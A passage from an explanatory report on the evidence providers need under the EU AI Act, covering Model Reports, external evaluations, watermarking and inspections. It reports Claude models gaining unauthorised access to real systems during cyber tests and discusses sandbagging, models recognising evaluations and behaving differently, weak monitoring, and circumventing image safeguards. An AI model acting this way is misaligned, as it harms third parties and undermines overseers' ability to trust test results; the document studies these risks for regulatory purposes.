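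The chairs who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that it would apply to only about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warned that the computing threshold may soon fail to single out the most advanced models. They cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed it within a few years, and urged the Commission to update the threshold.

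### The contents of a Model Report

Signatories of the safety chapter write two main documents. The Safety and Security Framework contains the provider's general rules for managing systemic risks. It normally divides each risk into tiers based on what a model can do and describes the safeguards each tier requires. The Model Report applies these rules to a particular model and explains why the provider considers it safe enough to release.

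| Part of the Model Report | Required content | What a reader can check |
|---|---|---|
| Model description | Architecture, training, capabilities, versions on the market, and the principles the model should follow | Whether the provider tested the versions it sells |
| Risk analysis | Risks identified, with estimates of their probability and severity, with and without safeguards | Whether the estimates follow from the tests |
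| Evaluations | All relevant results, the methods and scoring, comparisons with people where applicable, and sample inputs and outputs | Whether the samples support the scores |
| Safeguards | Safety and security measures and the limits of the safety measures | Whether anyone tried to defeat them |
| Reasons for proceeding | Why the risks are acceptable, the safety margin, and the conditions under which this would no longer hold | Whether one of those conditions has since occurred |
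| External reports | Any available reports from outside evaluators, or the reason none took part | Whether the outsiders reached the same conclusion |
| Changes | Plans for the next six months and, in an update, a dated log of what has changed and why | Whether the old results still apply |

Every report must cover four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Providers must also look for other systemic risks, and the Code's examples include risks to non-discrimination. Still, the report on the model behind the ranking tool would probably contain much more about biological weapons than about job applications.

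Providers' statements of what would invalidate their reasoning are especially useful to a regulator. Suppose a provider considers the risk of cyberattacks acceptable because its model cannot break into a company network without expert help. It could state that a single unaided break-in would overturn this judgment. The AI Office would then know which later test result should lead to a new assessment, and the provider could not easily reinterpret that result.

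The Code requires at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. A sample of five can miss occasional misbehaviour. In a UK government test of Claude Mythos 5, the model took actions outside the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs. Five transcripts drawn at random from those 43 would include none of the nine about 29% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples, and providers must also supply any transcript that materially affects the understanding of a risk, even if it was not randomly selected.

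The provider must give the AI Office the report by the time it places the model on the market. The report must be unredacted except where national security law requires redactions. A provider acting in good faith may take up to 15 more business days if it immediately submits an interim report with its reasons for proceeding and any major changes in the risks. If the provider deliberately changes a model in a way that undermines those reasons, it must finish a new assessment and report before it releases the change.

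Providers must also update the report on their most capable models at least every six months unless, for example, nothing relevant has changed or a more capable model will follow within a month. They keep the detailed evaluation records for at least ten years. The public receives only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks.

### Standards for evaluations

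The Code requires evaluations to have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means the result is accurate for the test setting. Providers can support it with sufficiently large samples, repeated runs, a check that the test questions were not in the training data, and close reading of transcripts. External validity means the result is a usable guide to the model's behaviour outside the test. To support this, the provider should document how the test environment differed from the real world. An evaluation is reproducible if others can obtain consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

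Evaluators must also try to draw out the model's full ability, which is called elicitation. A model might fail a hacking task because it lacked a suitable tool or enough time, and a determined criminal could provide both. The Code therefore requires evaluators to match the skill of people who might misuse the model, and to test it with the tools that ordinary users are likely to give it. They must also minimise the risk of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately performs below its ability.

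Supplier scores are a poor guide for the company behind the ranking tool. Tests of dangerous capabilities measure the most a model can do, often with its safeguards removed, whereas recruiters need to know how it behaves in ordinary use at the settings the company has chosen.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, a report by the security company Irregular, gives such capability results for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which solved 20 of 22 small hacking challenges at least once. This measure suits cyberattacks, because an attacker can try repeatedly and needs only one success, but it would be useless for recruitment, where a tool could meet it by ranking a nurse correctly once in six attempts. On real software and hardware, Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, compared with 17% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither model solved any in the hardest category.

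A test can also be too easy to find a model's limits. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026, the research organisation METR (2026) tested the model on 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. METR could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so. It therefore also used trends in earlier models and information from Anthropic to conclude that Mythos 5 was probably unable to fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks.

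Evaluators must combine technical skill with knowledge of the risk. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications include a relevant PhD or three years' work in the field. Evaluators also need adequate computing power and engineering support and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal workings and to the version with the fewest safeguards. The Code considers at least 20 business days an appropriate evaluation period for most risks and methods. These standards apply to the full assessment before release. Providers may use simpler automated tests to monitor the model during development.

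### Independent external evaluators

In addition to the provider's own tests, the Code requires qualified external evaluators to test the model unless one of two exceptions applies. The first covers a model that is about as safe as, or safer than, one already assessed. The provider must not foresee any materially different way for the harm to occur, and the new model must score no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not raise the risk. The second applies if the provider searched early, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and still could not appoint anyone suitable. The provider must then allow for the added uncertainty when it judges the risk.

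An evaluator counts as independent only if it does not depend on the provider financially or operationally and is free to reach its own conclusions. The Code also requires "adequate" access, information and time. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, report that evaluators often get too little of all three, and criticise the Code for not specifying what access is appropriate. The Code's list of examples gives some guidance, but a provider can still argue that a particular test does not require access to the model's internal workings.

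METR's assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1 was mainly a review of Anthropic's evidence, although METR also ran a few tests of its own (METR, 2026). The information from Anthropic included scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. METR had access to the model for 10 business days, half the period in the Code's example. It did the work unpaid, which removes one possible source of dependence, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text.

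Such an assessment can reveal weak reasoning or missing tests, but it cannot easily detect an error in the 212 scores. A Model Report should therefore show which results outsiders produced and which they only read.

### Responsibility within the provider

Somebody at the provider has to act on these findings. The Code separates four responsibilities for systemic risk, and presumes that a provider has allocated them properly if it follows this pattern:

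| Responsibility | Who holds it |
|---|---|
| Oversight | A committee of the supervisory board, or another independent body |
| Ownership of the risk | Executives who run the business that creates it, such as the head of research |
| Support and monitoring | An executive such as a chief risk officer, who must not also run research or products |
| Assurance | Internal audit or a similar function, with outside help as appropriate |

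The Code's allocation of responsibilities addresses a conflict of interest that also affects test reports for the ranking tool, where the head of product may benefit from approving a release. Under this allocation, the head of research still manages the risk, but another executive monitors how well it is managed.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published in October 2026, examines how to interpret these rules. It concentrates on the four responsibilities because it identifies them as most in need of clarification. It combines legal analysis with practices from other safety-critical industries to produce priorities for providers and a detailed checklist. It also covers the staff, money, information and computing power needed by the people who hold these responsibilities, and the duty to promote a healthy attitude to risk.

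A provider could use the checklist to prepare its Framework, which must describe who holds each responsibility. The AI Office would also need records of past decisions, because an organisation chart does not show whether the chief risk officer has ever delayed a model. The Code requires providers to keep track of key decisions and to produce this information on request.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

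Full Model Reports need not be public, so outsiders have to judge this kind of evidence from similar documents. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, contains an extended argument about misalignment, the possibility that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. The argument rests on claims including that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities and that severe, undetected misalignment throughout a model's behaviour is very unlikely. The report also lists limitations of this argument.

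Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment was indeed low in July 2026, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

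The conclusion and the evidence for it can therefore merit different assessments. An argument based on limited capabilities also weakens as models become more capable, so a provider that uses one in a Model Report should name the capability that would invalidate it.

The reviewers worked from Anthropic's internal version of the report, which included examples left out of the public version. Those examples led them to believe that the company's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

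Jurkovic and colleagues describe their review as relatively lightweight because they had access only to the report, not the underlying data. Anthropic had the right to redact the review or veto its publication but did neither. METR made minor changes after receiving Anthropic's comments but kept its conclusions.

METR had much more access for two further publications in November. In the *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from models automating AI research had been low in mid-July, but thought the models might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold by then. Such a disagreement would matter in a Model Report even if the AI Office accepted the overall conclusion, because a model's tier determines which safeguards it needs under the Code.

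An external review can also improve the document. In May 2026, METR (2026) found that the corresponding section of an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR reviewed planned changes and expected Anthropic to include them in the public version. A favourable final review could therefore mean that the first draft was sound or that the provider had corrected serious faults, so the AI Office should ask for the evaluators' comments on earlier drafts.

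### Flaws in the test environment

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures whether a model can carry out a complete cyberattack by itself on a simulated network. AISI notes that these networks lack the active defenders and defensive tools of a well-protected company, and that a model is not penalised for setting off alarms. Success is therefore evidence that a model can carry out a long attack by itself, but much weaker evidence about whether an alert security team would stop it.

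Tests can also be more realistic than the testers intended. The nine runs of Claude Mythos 5 mentioned above affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its standard practice for cyber tests at the time. AISI has since ended that practice, and by October it had published an update on making its test environment more secure.

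In four other incidents, Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems during tests that an outside partner had built. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts, and Anthropic discovered the fourth incident only after gathering records for METR. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar or greater severity.

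The first search could easily have led to a false report that there were only three incidents. A provider that reports finding no other cases should therefore specify which transcripts it searched, how it selected them and what kinds of behaviour the search could detect.

### Reporting standards for model evaluations

Evaluation reports often omit the details that would reveal such problems. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), by McCaslin and colleagues, proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether models could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It sets out 28 criteria in six categories and gives examples of good reporting. Developers can use it as a checklist before publishing a report, and outsiders can use it to assess the finished report.

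For example, readers can learn little from a score of 70% on questions about virology if the report does not explain where the questions came from, how experts did on them, or how hard the testers tried to get correct answers from the model. The standard concerns whether readers can judge an evaluation, so a fully reported test could still be a poor one.

*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compares three developers' model reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM standard. All three reports appeared before STREAM, so the developers could not have followed it. The comparison can show which details developers left out at the time, but three old reports are weak evidence about the reports of late 2026. The comparison also covers only chemical and biological risk, and the current version of STREAM has no criteria for tests of hacking or loss of control.

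The AI Office could apply similar criteria to Model Reports, which must already explain how evaluators ran and scored each test and how the results compare with human performance. The company with the ranking tool could use the same method for its own file, replacing the questions about pathogens with questions about applicants and recruiters.

### Models that recognise tests

If a model can tell that it is being tested, it may behave better in the test than in use. This would especially undermine evidence about alignment, because evaluators want to know what the model does when it has an opportunity to misbehave. A model could also hide a dangerous ability by deliberately failing tests for it.

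In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. When a test example was paired with a real one, the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, rated the test example as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time. People did so about 92% of the time. Both were better at recognising tests in which the model acted as an agent than tests in ordinary conversation. Those models are now old, and the study did not show that recognising a test changed their behaviour.

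The concern has continued with newer models. In March 2026, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and saw a risk that test recognition weakened the alignment results. In its August report, Anthropic lists the same problem as a limitation and acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes.

Searching a model's written reasoning for phrases such as "this looks like a test" can miss cases where the model recognises a test without writing that down. Evaluators can also make tests more like real work, or compare behaviour in tests with records of actual use. Providers should state in the Model Report which of these checks they made. The Code requires evaluators to minimise the risk of deception, which it defines to include recognising an evaluation and deliberately underperforming.

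Recognizing a test can make a model look more dangerous as well as safer, because a model that expects no real victims might take actions that it would refuse elsewhere. In the four incidents, Claude had been told that it was in a simulation, and it broke into real systems.

### Confidentiality and disclosure

Developers have two main reasons to keep evidence confidential. Details of how they train and use models could help competitors, and a description of a safeguard's weaknesses could help someone bypass it. The Code accepts both as reasons to remove material from public summaries. They are weaker reasons to withhold evidence from the AI Office, which must treat what it receives as confidential.

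Redactions for commercial reasons can cover a large part of the evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic allowed METR to publish its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could disclose that evidence had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers therefore know that evidence is missing but cannot check how METR interpreted it, which is a serious limitation because METR considered much of that evidence open to several interpretations.

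Cotra (2026), who took part in a METR investigation but writes in a personal capacity, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* for publishing as much of the underlying evidence as possible. Companies mostly learn about each other's safety methods from public documents, because sharing details privately with competitors is difficult. Publication also allows contributions from outside scientists, who do not profit from faster development as company staff do. It makes evaluators accountable too, because readers can tell a thorough investigation from a friendly one.

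Cotra also doubts that verification is the most urgent task, because companies' claims about loss of control are still too general to confirm or refute. Outsiders should first help to produce more concrete evidence. Complete disclosure is also unrealistic. METR's own report on an earlier incident included a section on methods but left out its researchers' code and the instructions they had given to AI models.

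Giving outsiders more access does not settle the dispute. According to a Japanese news report (Akinai, 2026), in October 2026 Anthropic began giving six METR staff nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk team, and it has no veto over publication of their risk analysis. The November assessment shows that an evaluator may be free to publish its conclusions while the company still withholds the facts behind them.

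The case for secrecy is strongest for training methods and for instructions on disabling a monitor. It is weaker for the number of failures or the share of activity the monitor covered, because a company can often publish these figures without revealing those methods or instructions. If the figures are also kept secret, more depends on the AI Office's ability to assess the full report. The chairs who drafted the safety chapter recommended expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff.

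### What the ranking tool's provider can use

The company behind the ranking tool has no general right to see the supplier's Model Report, which goes to the AI Office. It can read any public summary, use the documentation it receives under Article 53, and ask for more in the written agreement that Article 25 requires. The table shows what the company can take from these sources and what it has to test.

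| Supplier's evidence | Use for the ranking tool | Test the company still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable use policy | Check whether the supplier permits recruitment and on what conditions | Whether the tool's screens enforce those conditions |
| Languages and maximum input length | Rule out unsuitable models | Accuracy on German CVs, and whether the tool drops the end of long ones |
| Training data description | Identify likely gaps, such as few foreign diplomas | Error rates for applicants with those diplomas |
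| General bias evaluations | Choose which biases to investigate first | Differences between groups in actual rankings |
| Resistance to hidden instructions | Compare suppliers | Whether hidden text in a CV changes its rank |
| Tests for weapons or loss of control | Background on the model's general risks | None for ranking accuracy; these results do not bear on it |

The company should ask exactly which model version and settings produced each result, because the supplier may have tested the model for bias without the ranking tool's instructions and scoring rules.

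A language model may also recognise the company's own tests, which could affect the results. For example, it may detect the pattern in pairs of CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. The company could spread such pairs across realistic lists of applicants, vary their layouts, and submit each CV in a separate session. If the difference in results between names grew when the test was harder to recognise, the company should rely on the less favourable result.

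Changing the model can also change the company's legal role. Under Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company normally becomes the provider of a modified general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Fine-tuning a large model on 6,000 job applications would use far less. The company would still be the provider of only the ranking tool, but it would have to repeat its own tests, because the supplier tested the model before the change.

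## Evidence for prohibited practices, transparency duties and exemptions

Most AI systems are neither high-risk nor general-purpose models, so their providers do not have to write a technical file. Some still need evidence. An image generator needs safeguards that keep it outside the Act's prohibitions, and a tool that processes job applications without evaluating them needs a written reason for its exemption. The table separates the Act's requirements from what a prudent provider would add.

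| Provider's position | Legal duty | Prudent addition |
|---|---|---|
| System close to a prohibited practice | Stay outside the ban; no set document | Dated safeguard tests, and a log of reported misuse and corrections |
| System in Annex III, but exempt | Written assessment before release, and an entry in the EU database | Tests showing that the system does not alter or judge what it processes |
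| Chatbot or content generator | A working notice or mark; no set document | Screenshots, user tests and detection rates |
| Any other system | Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | A page explaining why no other category applies |

### Staying outside the prohibitions

Article 5 prescribes no documents, so a provider can choose how to show that its system is lawful. Sometimes a description of the system's inputs is enough. For example, the Act bans emotion recognition in workplaces, but defines it as inferring emotions or intentions from biometric data. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) treat facial expressions, posture and typing rhythm as biometric data, but not the content of typed text. The ranking tool's provider could show that its software reads only the text of CVs. If it added video interviews,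 it would also need to show that the software does not infer emotions from applicants' faces or voices.

The ban on sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material calls for more evidence, because many general image generators could produce such material. A provider may not release a system intended for that purpose. Under Article 5(1a), it also may not release a general system if all of the following are true:

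1. Such material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome.
2. Users can obtain it without significant technical modification.
3. The provider has not built in "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures" and similar protections that dependably block such material and deal with misuse once someone notices or reports it.

If the underlying model can produce such images, the dispute will usually be about the safeguards, even if the provider argues that its system produces them only rarely and by accident.

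Recital 12, in the Official Journal of the European Union, gives examples of safeguards, including data cleaning, refusal training, filters on prompts and outputs, usage restrictions and abuse detection. Safeguards are adequate only if they match the state of the art, "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of prohibited material, and allow for foreseeable attempts to get around them. A provider could hardly demonstrate prevention without test results. Recitals are not binding, but this one is the best available guide to what "adequate" means.

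A test record for an invented photo-editing app might contain these figures.

| Test | Attempts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Direct requests in 12 languages | 3,000 | No prohibited images |
| Misspellings, coded words and fictional settings | 3,000 | 6 prohibited images |
| Uploaded photo, altered in several small steps | 1,000 | 14 prohibited images |
| Lawful requests, such as swimwear and anatomical drawings | 2,000 | 90 wrongly refused |

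By the rule of three, the true failure rate for direct requests is probably below 1 in 1,000. But step-by-step edits succeed 1.4% of the time, so if attempts are independent, a user who makes 50 has about an even chance of obtaining a prohibited image. That looks like a reproducible outcome, which an overall figure of 20 failures in 7,000 attempts, or 0.3%, would hide.

The provider should correct this weakness before release, for instance by comparing each edited image with the original upload, then repeat the test with new prompts and keep both sets of results. The Act does not require providers to count wrongly refused requests, but doing so shows whether the filter achieves its results by blocking lawful uses. The ban does not cover cartoonish bodies, realistic nudes of people nobody could identify, or clothing try-on apps that leave intimate parts covered.

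Some providers offer systems for making intimate images of consenting adults. Under Recital 12, their safeguards should include a reliable way to collect and demonstrate the depicted person's consent. A box where the uploader declares "I have permission" would be weak evidence because it records only the uploader's word.

Providers also have to add to the evidence after release. A useful log would record each reported way around the safeguards, the fix and the result of retesting. Recital 12 takes account of how the provider distributes the system. A website operator can quickly change a filter for all users, but the publisher of an open-source model cannot change copies that people have already downloaded.

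Deployers breach the ban only if they use a system for the purpose of making prohibited material. An advertising agency that accidentally generates such an image does not breach it, even if the provider's safeguards were inadequate.

### Lawful red-teaming

Testing these safeguards can create a legal problem, because a successful attack produces the material the law prohibits. For images of adults, testers can use photographs of volunteers who have explicitly consented to having intimate images generated of them.

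Consent cannot solve the problem for child sexual abuse material. Article 5 makes an exception where a "without right" defence applies under national law. Under Recital 13, this exception includes the legitimate use of a system for red-teaming and evaluation to assess whether it complies with the prohibition. The recital helps testers, but it does not create a defence in criminal law. A provider with testers in three countries would have to check the law in each before testing.

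A cautious provider could switch off the image generator and test only whether the prompt filter rejects the requests. This avoids producing illegal images but leaves the output filter untested. The provider should record this limit and who, if anyone, had legal authority to run the remaining tests.

The EU's ban on AI apps that create sexual images without consent took effect before the Commission had finalised its guidelines. The draft guidelines are open for consultation until 8 January 2027, according to the Swedish news report *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (Techkoll, 2026). The law firm Cooley points out that the ban has no exemption for systems already on the market, so older image generators need the same evidence as new ones.

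### The exemption in Article 6(3)

Annex III lists uses by area, but some software in those areas does only minor tasks. Article 6(3) exempts a system that meets at least one of four conditions and does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The examples below follow the Commission's draft guidelines.

| Condition | Qualifies | Does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Confirming a lawyer's bar membership in an official register | Labelling documents "useful" or "less useful" |
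| Improving the result of a completed human activity | Flagging contradictions in a finished report | Proposing a substantially different decision |
| Detecting patterns in past decisions, without replacing or influencing them unless a person properly reviews the case | Auditing anonymised hiring decisions for bias | An audit that also evaluates the recruiters' personal characteristics |
| Preparing for an assessment | Showing an official the relevant legal provisions | Recommending an outcome for the case |

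The European Commission reads these conditions narrowly because the exemption removes protections for fundamental rights. It also rejects any separate assessment of how risky a system is. A provider cannot get its ranking tool exempted from the high-risk class by proving that the tool is unusually accurate, since accuracy is not one of the conditions.

A system covered by Annex III is always high-risk if it profiles people. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, health or reliability. Using people's age or height to predict how well they would do a job is profiling, but simply grouping them by age or height is not necessarily profiling.

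Some recruitment software needs no exemption because it falls outside Annex III. The draft guidelines give the example of a program that only looks for discriminatory wording in job advertisements. Its provider does not have to write an exemption record or register the program.

### A CV formatter and the ranking tool

Suppose the company also sells a formatter that arranges the information in every CV under standard headings, without adding a score. The draft guidelines treat converting file formats and sorting degrees into standard categories as preparatory tasks, as long as the software gives them no evaluative weight. The formatter would therefore count as preparatory.

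The ranking tool does not qualify for the exemption, for two independent reasons. The guidelines treat a score or ranking as a value judgement, which goes beyond a procedural or preparatory task. The tool also profiles applicants, because it uses their personal data to evaluate their suitability. The recruiter's freedom to ignore the list does not change this, because a provider cannot obtain the exemption just by requiring human involvement.

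Article 6(4) requires the provider of an exempt system to document its assessment before release. The Commission's draft lists four items for this record, which the table applies to both products.

| Item | CV formatter | Ranking tool |
|---|---|---|
| Intended purpose | Puts CVs into one layout without adding, removing or judging information | Orders applicants by suitability |
| Why Annex III covers it | Processes job applications for recruiters, point 4(a) | Evaluates candidates, point 4(a) |
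| Condition met, and why | Narrow procedural and preparatory task: changes only the presentation | None |
| Why it does no profiling | Evaluates no aspect of the applicant | No truthful answer is possible |

The formatter's record should rely on both conditions, because the draft guidelines are inconsistent about similar software. They exempt a tool that organises CVs in a searchable database and describe its work as a narrow procedural task, but they cite point (d), which covers preparatory tasks, instead of point (a).

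The draft calls for descriptions and reasons but does not expressly call for tests, though the company would still be wise to run some. If the formatter contains a language model that drops foreign nursing diplomas, recruiters will judge those applicants on incomplete CVs, and the statement that the tool removes nothing will be false. The company could compare 500 original CVs with the formatted versions and count the missing or altered entries, separately for domestic and foreign qualifications.

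A small change to a system can end its exemption. In another example from the draft, software that writes job descriptions is exempt if a recruiter supplies the tasks and required qualifications, but high-risk if it works out the qualifications itself, because those qualifications help determine who gets the job. The searchable CV database would probably lose its exemption if it began sorting results by "best match".

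The same can happen when a provider combines products, because the Commission treats several components as a single system if together they materially influence a decision. The formatter is exempt when sold alone to recruiters, but if it prepares CVs for the ranking tool, it becomes part of a high-risk system and its tests belong in that system's technical file.

### Registration without the grounds

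The provider of an exempt system must also register it in the EU database. The Commission proposed abolishing this duty in the Digital Omnibus, but Cooley reports that Parliament and the Council kept the duty and shortened the database entry.

The amended text in the European Commission's *Annex VIII* requires contact details, the system's name, its intended purpose, the condition the provider relies on, and whether the system is still on the market. The Omnibus deleted points 7 and 9 of Section B. In the original wording, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, point 7 required "a short summary of the grounds" for the exemption, and point 9 required a list of the member states where the system was available.

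Entries are public, except in areas such as law enforcement and migration. An employer or a rejected applicant can see that the formatter's provider relies on the condition for narrow procedural tasks, but can't see why the provider believes it applies. The reason given in Recital 22 of the Omnibus for the shorter entry is that it is more proportionate for systems that pose no significant risk. That reason depends on the provider having classified the system correctly, which the summary would have helped outsiders judge.

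Providers must still document their full reasoning, and national authorities can request it. The draft guidelines encourage deployers to check the database before they buy an exempt system. Because the entry no longer gives the grounds for the exemption, an employer would do better to ask the provider for the documented reasoning. A provider with a sound case has little to lose by voluntarily publishing a summary.

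### The state of the classification guidelines

The Commission published its draft guidelines on high-risk AI on 19 May 2026. Its original deadline was 2 February, according to IAPP's *European Commission delivers draft high-risk AI guidelines after delays*. *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, from the compliance software company Secure Privacy, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not appear to have adopted one by early December.

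Even the final guidelines will not bind the courts, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. But market surveillance authorities will probably start from the Commission's reading. A provider that disagrees with one of the guidelines' examples should explain why in the Article 6(4) record and note which version it used.

Classification was difficult before these examples existed. In 2023 the German initiative appliedAI assessed 106 business AI systems under the draft Act. It classed 18% as high-risk and 42% as low-risk, but could not classify the other 40%. The assessment predates the final wording of the exemption, so it is now mainly of historical interest.

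The more recent TERE4AI study covered only two systems, so it cannot show how many unclear cases remain.

### Notices and machine-readable marks

The Act requires chatbot providers to tell users that they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious, but it does not require them to keep a file on the notice. To prove that the notice was there, a provider could keep dated screenshots of it in every language and on every type of device. It could also check whether people noticed it by asking a sample of users afterwards what they thought they were talking to.

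Article 50(2) requires outputs to carry a machine-readable mark so that software can detect their artificial origin. The duty does not cover assistance with standard editing, or systems that do not substantially alter the user's input. The CV formatter could rely on this exception. If the company added a feature that drafts rejection letters, it would need to mark the letters.

The marking method must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible, taking account of cost, the type of content and the state of the art. The Act does not define these four qualities, but each suggests something to measure.

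| Quality | Plausible meaning | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | A detector finds the mark | Share of marked output that the detector recognises |
| Interoperable | Other companies' software can read the mark | Results with outside detectors |
| Robust | The mark survives ordinary handling | Detection after cropping, compression or a screenshot |
| Reliable | A positive result can be trusted | Share of unmarked content that the detector wrongly flags |

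Small error rates can still cause many false accusations. Suppose a detector recognises 95% of marked images and wrongly flags 1% of unmarked ones. If 200 of 10,000 images carry the mark, it will correctly flag 190 and wrongly flag 98. About a third of the flagged images will be unmarked, so the provider should report both rates.

Watermarks are harder to protect against deliberate removal. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Image Watermarks Are Provably Removable Using Generative AI*, added noise to marked images and used a generative model to reconstruct them. This removed most of the invisible marks they tested while keeping the images visually similar. Marks that changed an image's overall composition were harder to remove. A provider that tests only cropping and compression should therefore not claim that its mark withstands deliberate removal.

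Metadata, which is information attached to a file, is lost when someone copies the text of a letter into an email. A text watermark slightly favours certain words, so a three-line rejection letter may be too short for reliable detection.

Software that guesses from writing style whether text is AI-generated is a poor substitute for marking the text. In *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023) tested seven such detectors on 91 essays from an English test for foreign students. On average, the detectors wrongly classed about 61% of the essays as AI-written. Newer detectors may do better, but the study shows why a provider should measure false alarms separately for different groups of writers.

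The Act provides for a code of practice on marking. The first draft, from December 2025, proposed combining several kinds of mark because no single technique was sufficient. It also called for tests of detection errors and of the marks' resistance to common alterations and attacks. A provider should base its tests on the current version of the code.

Under the amended Article 50(7), the Commission assesses whether the code is adequate and can adopt common rules if it is not. Following the code does not create a presumption of conformity, so a signatory still needs its own results. If the company's supplier already marks the language model's text, the company should test finished letters, because its own templates and editing may weaken the mark.

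### Systems without a required file

The European Parliament describes systems with minimal or no risk as unregulated, which is accurate except for the AI literacy duty. For example, the AI Act does not require a company that sells a spam filter to test it or keep any record of how it works.

Article 95 encourages voluntary codes of conduct, through which providers can apply some or all of the high-risk requirements to systems that are not high-risk. The codes should have clear objectives and indicators for measuring progress. For example, a provider might promise to publish its filter's error rates every year. The value of that promise as evidence depends on the published figures, which the Act does not require anyone to check. The Commission also runs the AI Pact, which invites companies to prepare voluntarily for the Act's main duties.

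Other laws may require documents that the AI Act does not. The Cyber Resilience Act covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU. From December 2027 it will require a manufacturer of downloadable spam-filtering software to assess the cybersecurity risks and keep technical documentation. The European Commission has published practical guidance for businesses of all sizes (*Commission publishes new guidance to support timely Cyber Resilience Act implementation*). Data protection law may also require an impact assessment if the software processes personal data in a way that poses a high risk to people.

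A provider of a minimal-risk system can protect itself with one dated page that states the intended purpose and explains why no stricter category applies. It should also keep copies of its advertisements, because they help define that purpose. For example, software that helps jobseekers improve their own CVs falls outside Annex III. If the sales team starts offering it to employers for finding the best applicants, the page will no longer be accurate, and the provider will need a technical file.

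## What inspectors can demand and what inspections have found

The AI Act and Regulation (EU) 2019/1020, the EU's general law on product inspections, give national market surveillance authorities their powers to inspect AI systems. From December 2027, authorities can use these powers to enforce the high-risk duties for recruitment tools.

### From a document request to the authority's own tests

An inspection will usually begin with a reasoned request for documents. Under Article 21, reproduced in activeMind.legal's *Article 21*, the provider must supply everything needed to show that its system conforms, in an official EU language chosen by the authority's country. A company that wrote its file in German may have to translate it for an inspector in Latvia. The authority can also ask for the system's automatic logs if the provider controls them.

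The provider decides which documents demonstrate conformity, so its answer may leave out unfavourable material. According to the European Commission's *Article 74*, paragraph 12 requires providers to give the authority full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and test data, as far as the authority needs them to do its work. If the company behind the ranking tool ran five bias tests and filed three, an inspector could use this access to find the other two.

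Source code is harder to obtain. Article 74(13) requires the authority to show that it needs the code to assess conformity, and that tests and checks based on the provider's data and documents have been exhausted or proved insufficient. An inspector checking whether the ranking tool ignores employment dates would therefore have to submit CVs that differ only in their dates before asking for the code.

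Inspectors may learn little from the code of such a tool, because the scores depend largely on another firm's language model. Under Article 75(3), reproduced by Springlex, an authority can turn to the AI Office if it has made every appropriate effort to get information about the model and cannot finish its investigation without it. The AI Office must then supply, within 30 days, whatever information it considers relevant.

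Authorities can also test a system themselves. Regulation 2019/1020 lets them carry out unannounced inspections and acquire samples under a cover identity, and Article 74(5) of the AI Act lets them do both remotely. An inspector could pose as an employer, subscribe to the ranking tool and test the version that customers receive, so the company could not prepare a special version for the inspection.

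### The AI Office's powers

If the language model's developer sold its own ranking tool, the AI Office would inspect that tool under Articles 75 to 75d, which the Digital Omnibus added or amended. Articles 91 and 92 govern the Office's checks on the models themselves. The table compares the three sets of powers.

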